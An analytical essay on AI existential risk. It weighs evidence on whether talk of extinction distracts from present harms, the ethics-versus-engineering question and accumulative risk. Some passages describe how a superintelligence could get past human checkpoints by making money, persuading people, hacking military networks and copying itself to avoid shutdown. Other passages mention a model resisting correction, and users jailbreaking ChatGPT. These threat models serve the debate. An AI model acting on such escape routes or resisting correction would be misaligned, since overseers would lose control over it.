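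Corsico (2024), in *Existential risk and the justice turn in bioethics*, argued that readers are entitled to know personal circumstances that play a significant role in someone's argument. That rule is fair, but it applies to both sides of this dispute. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay against making extinction a priority, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, who worried that speculation would crowd out nearer problems, was then a senior executive at Meta. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote Swoboda and colleagues' paper rejecting the distraction argument, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. People with a stake in AI policy have argued for both conclusions, so asking who benefits can't settle the matter.

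### What people think after reading about doom

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

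Participants in each experiment read five news headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that read none. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

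The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right about ordinary readers. In the third, they rose by 0.12, which could easily be chance after allowing for the number of tests.

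The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple testing. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 had been false, about three would still have passed the usual 5 percent test by chance. When they repeated the measurement in the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their reported figures for that experiment imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

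This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. In every group, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

However, the title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper claims more than they measured. A participant can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, because concern on a rating scale isn't limited in the way that attention, time and money are. A legislator who spends an afternoon on one bill has less time for others. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, or show how ministers, editors and foundations choose their priorities.

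### Did present harms lose out after 2023?

In a December 2023 blog post, Erich Grunewald, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, looked at real-world evidence on whether the surge of interest in extinction that spring had reduced the attention and money going to present harms. He works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, but he reported the evidence on both sides.

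Google searches for biased algorithms, AI ethics and several prominent critics had mostly held steady or risen. Grunewald also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. A one standard deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. He could not distinguish most other effects from zero. The model assumes that nothing else drives both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false, so even the clear results are weak evidence.

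He found no sign that funding had collapsed either. In 2023, the Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to groups that work on present harms, including Gebru's institute, DAIR. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on such work. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, though, so some of these decisions may have been under way before extinction risk became front-page news.

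People who deny any distraction will have the most trouble explaining his finding about the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said in advance that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do deal with them.

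None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, because ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything about AI. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles about the risks of AI in one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 400 the next year, 200 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms would have more than doubled, while its share fell from 80 to 50 percent. Whether talk of extinction reduced that coverage depends on whether journalists would otherwise have used the space of the other 200 articles for present harms, such as bias, or for something else, such as the share prices of chip companies.

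The same uncertainty applies to research money. A donor who pays for work on superintelligence might otherwise have paid for bed nets. The loss would then fall on people with malaria, not on people whom a biased algorithm has turned down for a loan. According to Jecker and colleagues, the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill concedes that his view favours moving resources from the global poor to the prevention of existential risk. Richards and colleagues also fear that a focus on extinction will distract people from climate change and pandemics, as well as from other problems with AI. Worry about extinction could therefore harm people, but not the ones identified in the distraction argument.

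The trade-off is simplest in teaching, because a course has a fixed length. But the available figures suggest that present problems lose little teaching time overall. If the lecturers in Hooper's study had replaced all nine of their topics on hypothetical futures with topics on present problems, the number of topics on present problems would have risen by 7 percent, from 127 to 136.

### Did fear of extinction steer the law?

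Critics make their most specific claim about legislation. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, says that the idea is already shaping policy. One of its examples is a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction.

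Their main American example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, helped to draft it. The bill was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It would have created an oversight board, required developers to test their models for safety, and made large companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues report that, according to critics, such proposals have shifted American debate from the problems AI causes now to speculative threats.

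The bill took up legislators' time, and many people regarded it as a model for a national law. But to show that it displaced work on present harms, someone would have to identify a bill on bias or surveillance that failed, or was never written, because of it. Bareis and colleagues identify none, and the most relevant source they cite for the claim is a newsletter by the technology writer Brian Merchant.

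The bill's fate also fits the claim poorly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks, in September 2024, the same month he signed bills addressing the present harms of deepfakes and digital replicas of actors. Swoboda and colleagues point out that one of his objections was that SB 1047 focused on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. One veto can't rule out a wider influence, because legislators can introduce a similar bill and a failed bill can still shape debate.

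SB 1047 also counts against the view that talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation. The people most worried about catastrophe wanted the state to test companies' models and hold companies liable, and Newsom was concerned that this would burden California's AI industry. Bareis and colleagues' other American examples are no stronger. They say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to American policy through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, but Andreessen thinks that delaying AI costs lives, nearly the opposite of what the bill's supporters believed.

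### The verdict of Swoboda and colleagues

Swoboda and colleagues wrote their paper, later published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, because critics of existential risk had mostly made their case in newspapers and blogs, without setting it out premise by premise. They reconstruct the distraction argument around four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

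For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down, so their influence on AI policy may not depend on talk of extinction.

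Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support. They are right so far, but they rely heavily on Grunewald's blog post and a handful of news stories, which are not enough to show that the argument is false. They also concede that trade-offs may exist. For example, cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do nothing to protect against a superintelligence.

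### Could extinction wait?

If extinction from AI is likely, it deserves a great deal of attention, even if other work gets less. Grunewald came to think that the debate about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little to argue about. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that people can take the danger seriously and still talk about present harms. But Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two arguments that critics make for putting present harms first, neither of which requires extinction to be impossible.

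According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only when combined with ordinary human failings. Engineers are careless, users trust machines too much, and regulators favour their friends. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". We already have good reasons to correct these failings, and correcting them would also protect us from extinction, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

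Swoboda and colleagues reply that even if researchers who don't know one another each act sensibly, others could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender can say that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every possible cause counts as a failing, the advice to correct human failings no longer tells anyone what to do. Making it useful requires working out which failings could lead to catastrophe, and that means studying the scenarios the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. For example, a hospital can protect patients from a faulty diagnostic program by having doctors check its answers, but this would do little against a system that gave correct answers until it was powerful enough to do without the doctors.

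Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting familiar failings would reduce many serious risks, but they are not convinced that this makes other research unnecessary. They add that people may not be able to correct these failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most respected researchers in the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

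The checkpoints argument comes largely from the *Noema* essay. Richards and colleagues observe that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argue that AI can't do any of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without us only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran automatically. Automating all of these would take a long time, and people could stop at each stage. They could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Steven Pinker similarly says "don't build one" if a doomsday computer would be dangerous.

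Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to work for it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. These abilities follow almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, so the reply applies less to weaker systems. It also doesn't fully address the point about dependence, since a program with plenty of money and many copies of itself would still need people to keep the power stations running.

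A superintelligence's dependence on people would not protect them much, though. Farmers depend on their hens and have reason to keep the species going, but this has not given hens much control over their lives. A superintelligence that needed human workers might have reason to keep humanity alive and obedient. Bostrom would still count this as an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise it or agree to stop there. Developers are often surprised by what a new model can do, and a company that stops may lose money to one that carries on. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, which shows that a company can stop voluntarily, though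 so far only briefly.

The checkpoints argument is a good reason not to treat extinction as an emergency above all others, provided that the warning signs will be clear and people will act on them. Richards and colleagues say the checkpoints would show when the danger had become pressing enough to deserve priority. But automation usually spreads one profitable factory at a time, and no single factory looks like the point to reconsider. Somebody has to decide in advance how much automation is too much and who has the authority to halt it, while most people still have more urgent things to worry about.

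## Is existential risk a matter for ethics, or for engineering and policy?

Deciding how much automation is too much sounds like a job for engineers, and giving someone the authority to halt it sounds like one for legislators. If both do their jobs well, ethicists may seem to have nothing to add, since few people need to be persuaded that human extinction would be bad.

### Müller's tests

Müller holds that a problem belongs to ethics only if it is unclear what is right. This test admits questions such as how much extinction risk a company may impose on other people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also chooses topics for their relevance to society and their theoretical interest. Existential risk meets both criteria because it concerns everyone and has made philosophers reconsider what intelligence is and how to treat tiny probabilities.

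Müller adds that obvious wrongs can still matter to AI ethics when technology makes them easier. One of his examples is a language model that enables somebody to build a virus. Releasing the virus would clearly be wrong, but it is harder to say whether a company may release a model that would help a thousand vaccine researchers and one terrorist.

He also gives five reasons why AI ethics should not be framed entirely as a matter of risk:

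1. Some ethical considerations are not about consequences.
2. People have to discuss how to evaluate consequences.
3. Technical discussion of how to avoid risks is not part of ethics.
4. Some bad consequences are already happening, so they are not risks.
5. AI ethics should also offer a positive vision of a future worth wanting.

Müller's point about technical discussion removes part of the subject from ethics. Working out how to stop an AI system from copying itself to another computer is engineering, like designing a car's brakes. But his points about consequences raise moral questions that remain after the engineering is done. His point about a future worth wanting does too, because someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would not object to a world where machines kept everyone alive, comfortable and powerless.

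### What the engineers can't settle

Suppose the engineers agree that a new AI system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that two more years of safety work would halve that risk. They also agree that the system would prevent 20 million deaths from disease every year. Waiting would avert about 40 million expected deaths from AI among the eight billion people now alive, but it would also allow about 40 million deaths from disease.

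The engineers now agree on every technical question, but they still don't know whether to wait. Many people think it is worse to kill someone through recklessness than to fail to cure them, which favours waiting. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and whether that counts as a loss depends on what, if anything, we owe to people who may never exist.

The distribution of risks and benefits also matters. Müller cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that an analysis of risk should identify who bears it, who may benefit, and who makes the decision. A mountaineer who accepts a 1 percent risk of death for the view fills all three roles. An AI company makes the decision and collects much of the profit, while nearly all the people who might die have no say.

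Engineers face moral questions about their own conduct too. For instance, an engineer who thinks her company's next system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe might ask whether she may keep working on it on the grounds that a less careful person would replace her. Older branches of engineering have professional rules for dangerous work. In his history of digital ethics, Müller writes that the American electrical and telephone industries won an exemption from the requirement that engineers be licensed. He thinks this may help explain why computer scientists usually don't see themselves as bound by the ethos of engineers.

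Policy also involves moral choices, even when lawyers write it. According to the Stanford entry, many philosophers helped governments and international bodies draw up ethical principles for AI between about 2015 and 2020, but policymakers listen to them much less now that they are writing laws. Philosophers probably can't help much with drafting clauses, but a law that allowed a company to launch any system with less than a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone would be accepting up to eight million expected deaths, and someone should have to justify accepting those deaths.

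### Whose values?

Alignment depends on moral choices even more directly, because engineers can't make a system match people's values until someone decides which people and which values. Iason Gabriel's paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates the technical task of building values into a system from the normative task of choosing them. In a passage quoted in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), he distinguishes the minimalist aim of tying AI to "some plausible schema of human value" and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of giving it the correct or best values for a whole society or the world.

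People can agree on the minimalist aim much more easily. A Catholic and a utilitarian who disagree about euthanasia can both want a medical AI system that doesn't kill patients by mistake. But they will disagree about what the system should do when a dying patient asks how to end her life. Its engineers can't avoid that choice, because having the system refuse to answer is also a choice.

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, their chapter for Véliz's handbook, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out that most technical discussion of alignment is framed around one person with one machine. A machine could serve its owner perfectly and still harm other people. If a thousand drivers each have an assistant that finds the fastest route, the assistants may send all of them past the same village school.

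*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel co-wrote, treats unfair systems in policing, health care and mortgage lending as real examples of misaligned values. A bank's biased lending algorithm resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine in that each pursues a goal that leaves out something people care about, but the major difference is that the bank can switch its algorithm off.

In October 2026, OpenAI had to choose values when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values because their instructions don't cover every situation. The new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five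 Core Values* (2026) reports that "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

These values can conflict, as when a father who has gambled away most of his savings asks an assistant to move the rest into his betting account. Faithfulness to his intent and respect for his agency seem to favour doing it, but harm minimization and care for his children favour refusing, or at least asking him to wait a day. Engineers can train a model to respond in any of these ways and measure how reliably it does so, but they can't learn from those measurements which way it should respond.

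Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. By Müller's test, such examples are not problems for ethics. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI admits that its present models don't fully meet the new Spec. OpenAI therefore still has both technical and moral work to do, and better training methods would help mainly with the technical work.

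OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer limits. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A private company therefore decides moral questions for people who never chose it, though publishing the Spec at least lets them object.

One of those decisions bears directly on existential risk. OpenAI wants its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations but remain under human oversight. A model that put its own values above its overseers' instructions might resist correction when it was wrong, while one that always obeyed would also obey a tyrant. Engineers working on the control problem need to know how much independence to aim for, which is partly a moral question.

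### How AI ethics and AI safety grew apart

Although they share these problems, AI ethics and AI safety have developed into separate communities. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says they differ mostly in emphasis. People in AI safety focus on systems powerful enough to compete with humanity for control, and people in AI ethics on present problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who started working on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and had thought the two terms were more or less synonyms until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

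Häggström expected people in AI ethics and AI safety to tell each other to be quiet, but he found that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, usually as the distraction argument. His own work is mostly on the safety side, and he relies on his reading and conversations, so his finding is weak evidence about the two communities. People in AI safety also had less reason to complain in 2023, when their subject was getting the headlines.

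Häggström sees AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that caution and regulation will slow AI down. But in a public debate in June 2023, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell joined Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, in arguing that AI poses no existential risk. Émile Torres groups AI safety with accelerationism because of their common origins. I think Häggström's alliance makes the most sense on the question of whether to regulate AI companies, and Mitchell's alliance with LeCun makes little sense there.

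Häggström's best argument for an alliance comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to give instructions for cooking methamphetamine and to produce racist slurs, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Alexander concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them have the same problem, which is that the leading companies can't control their systems.

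Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers into safety, ethics and mixed, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then sorted the authors by their papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

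This figure partly follows from how they sorted the authors. They defined safety authors as people who have written only safety papers, and ethics authors as people who have written only ethics papers. So no safety author can have written a paper with an ethics author, because the joint paper would have moved at least one of them into the mixed group. A fairer test would sort researchers by their early papers and then look at whom they worked with later.

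Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 5 percent of authors are on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of it reflects how much any such network depends on its best-connected members.

Roytburg and Miller's best evidence of a division is that only 9.5 percent of the papers contained keywords from both lists. That figure probably understates the overlap, since a paper that matched just one keyword could never count as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had a mixed record, so many researchers have at least some contact with both subjects. Roytburg and Miller didn't count citations, which would have shown whether the two sides read each other's work.

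They propose joint conference sessions with mixed review panels, and shared tests that would require a model to be both fair and hard to trick into misbehaving. They also want each field to use the other's methods. For example, safety researchers' tools for looking inside AI systems could help an auditor find out whether the bank's algorithm relies on where applicants used to live. Ethicists know how to involve the affected people in a design, which safety researchers need to do if they want to align a system with values other than their own.

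### Beyond near-term and long-term

People often describe AI ethics as concerned with near-term issues and AI safety with long-term ones. The distinction is confusing because "long-term" has several meanings. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, for instance, uses the term both for problems that may arise far in the future from much more advanced AI and for the long-term effects that present systems can have on race relations.

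Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, replace this distinction with four dimensions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme. Three problems might compare as follows:

| Problem | Capability of the AI | Timing of the effects | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan decisions | Present | Now | Well documented | Serious for those refused |
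| Surveillance that keeps a dictatorship in power | Present | Over decades | Uncertain | Could be permanent |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Far beyond present | Possibly within years | Very uncertain | Could kill everyone |

Surveillance doesn't fit the old distinction between near-term and long-term risks, because it uses existing technology but may do its worst damage long after the people who installed it have died. Superintelligence no longer fits the distinction either. Häggström notes that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates put it less than ten years away. He wants people to stop calling such risks long-term.

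In a 2023 paper on the debate over short-term and long-term AI risks, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommend evaluating a particular risk separately from the politics of risk. A company's motives for warning about extinction are then a separate matter from whether the warning is correct.

### From present harms to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to connect the fields by arguing that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which a sudden event, such as a superintelligence takeover, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". In her second type, accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't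 recover.

Her main example is set in 2040, though most of its causes already exist in a milder form. By then, personalised propaganda and deepfakes have made people distrust the news and their governments. States watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices have given criminals an enormous network of computers for launching attacks.

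Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots begin. The authorities struggle to restore order because people no longer know whom to believe. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

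A simple example shows how moderate harms could combine like this. Suppose a country recovers from a blackout unless its banks, news services and emergency services all fail. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all three fail once in a thousand blackouts. If years of misuse of AI triple each chance to 30 percent, all three fail 27 times in a thousand, which makes the disaster 27 times as likely.

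The end of Kasirzadeh's story is its least convincing part. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. COVID-19 spread around the world within months, and most economies recovered within a few years. A permanent catastrophe seems more likely to be one in which frightened people accept a dictator who restores order, and the surveillance system already in place makes him impossible to remove.

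In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI can be an existential "risk factor", a more modest claim that is easier to defend. The term is Ord's, and it means something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers, for instance, might not end humanity but could lead the countries involved to develop or use worse weapons.

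One of their examples is social media. Companies train algorithms to show people whatever keeps them on the site, which helps false claims about vaccines spread. If a much deadlier virus than COVID-19 appeared, too many people might refuse vaccination. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance this century of a virus that would end civilisation unless people cooperated, and that misinformation raises the chance that they fail to cooperate from 10 to 15 percent. The algorithms would then add 0.05 percentage points to existential risk, or one chance in 2,000.

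These figures are only illustrative, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer none of their own. They call any comparison of the sizes of such effects speculative at best. They also largely set aside AI's benefits, though AI could help scientists design a vaccine faster. Their paper therefore makes it plausible that present AI adds to some existential risks, but not that it raises the total.

The two kinds of risk call for different policies. To prevent a sudden takeover, Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for signs of a banking crisis. That network could include officials who check algorithms for fairness, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

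### Does the term still exclude anything?

If anything that weakens society can count as an existential risk, the term may stop being useful, because every minister could then claim to be reducing existential risk. Bad schools, for example, make it harder to fight a pandemic, and so do potholes that slow ambulances.

However, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose their influence to AI step by step, points out that Bostrom already counted slow catastrophes as existential risks in 2002. He called them "whimpers", and one of them was the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Kasirzadeh adds causes to the list but still requires that the outcome be extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover, so her definition excludes a depression or a war from which people recover.

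The objection is stronger against risk factors, because almost anything could be one to some tiny degree. People who use the term should therefore say which catastrophe they mean, how the factor makes it more likely, and roughly by how much. An added risk of one in 2,000 would deserve a government's attention, while potholes presumably add too little risk to mention.

Merging the fields could also distort how people judge present harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen rank AI's effects by how many sources of existential risk they influence. Tension between states ranks as particularly important because it affects five of their six sources. AI's effect on relations between states and their citizens, mostly through surveillance, "seems to be of less concern" because it affects only the risk of a permanent repressive regime. They stress that this ranking is highly uncertain, and it may be reasonable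 as a guide to existential risk. But a journalist whose government secretly tracks her through face recognition has been wronged even if that government falls next year.
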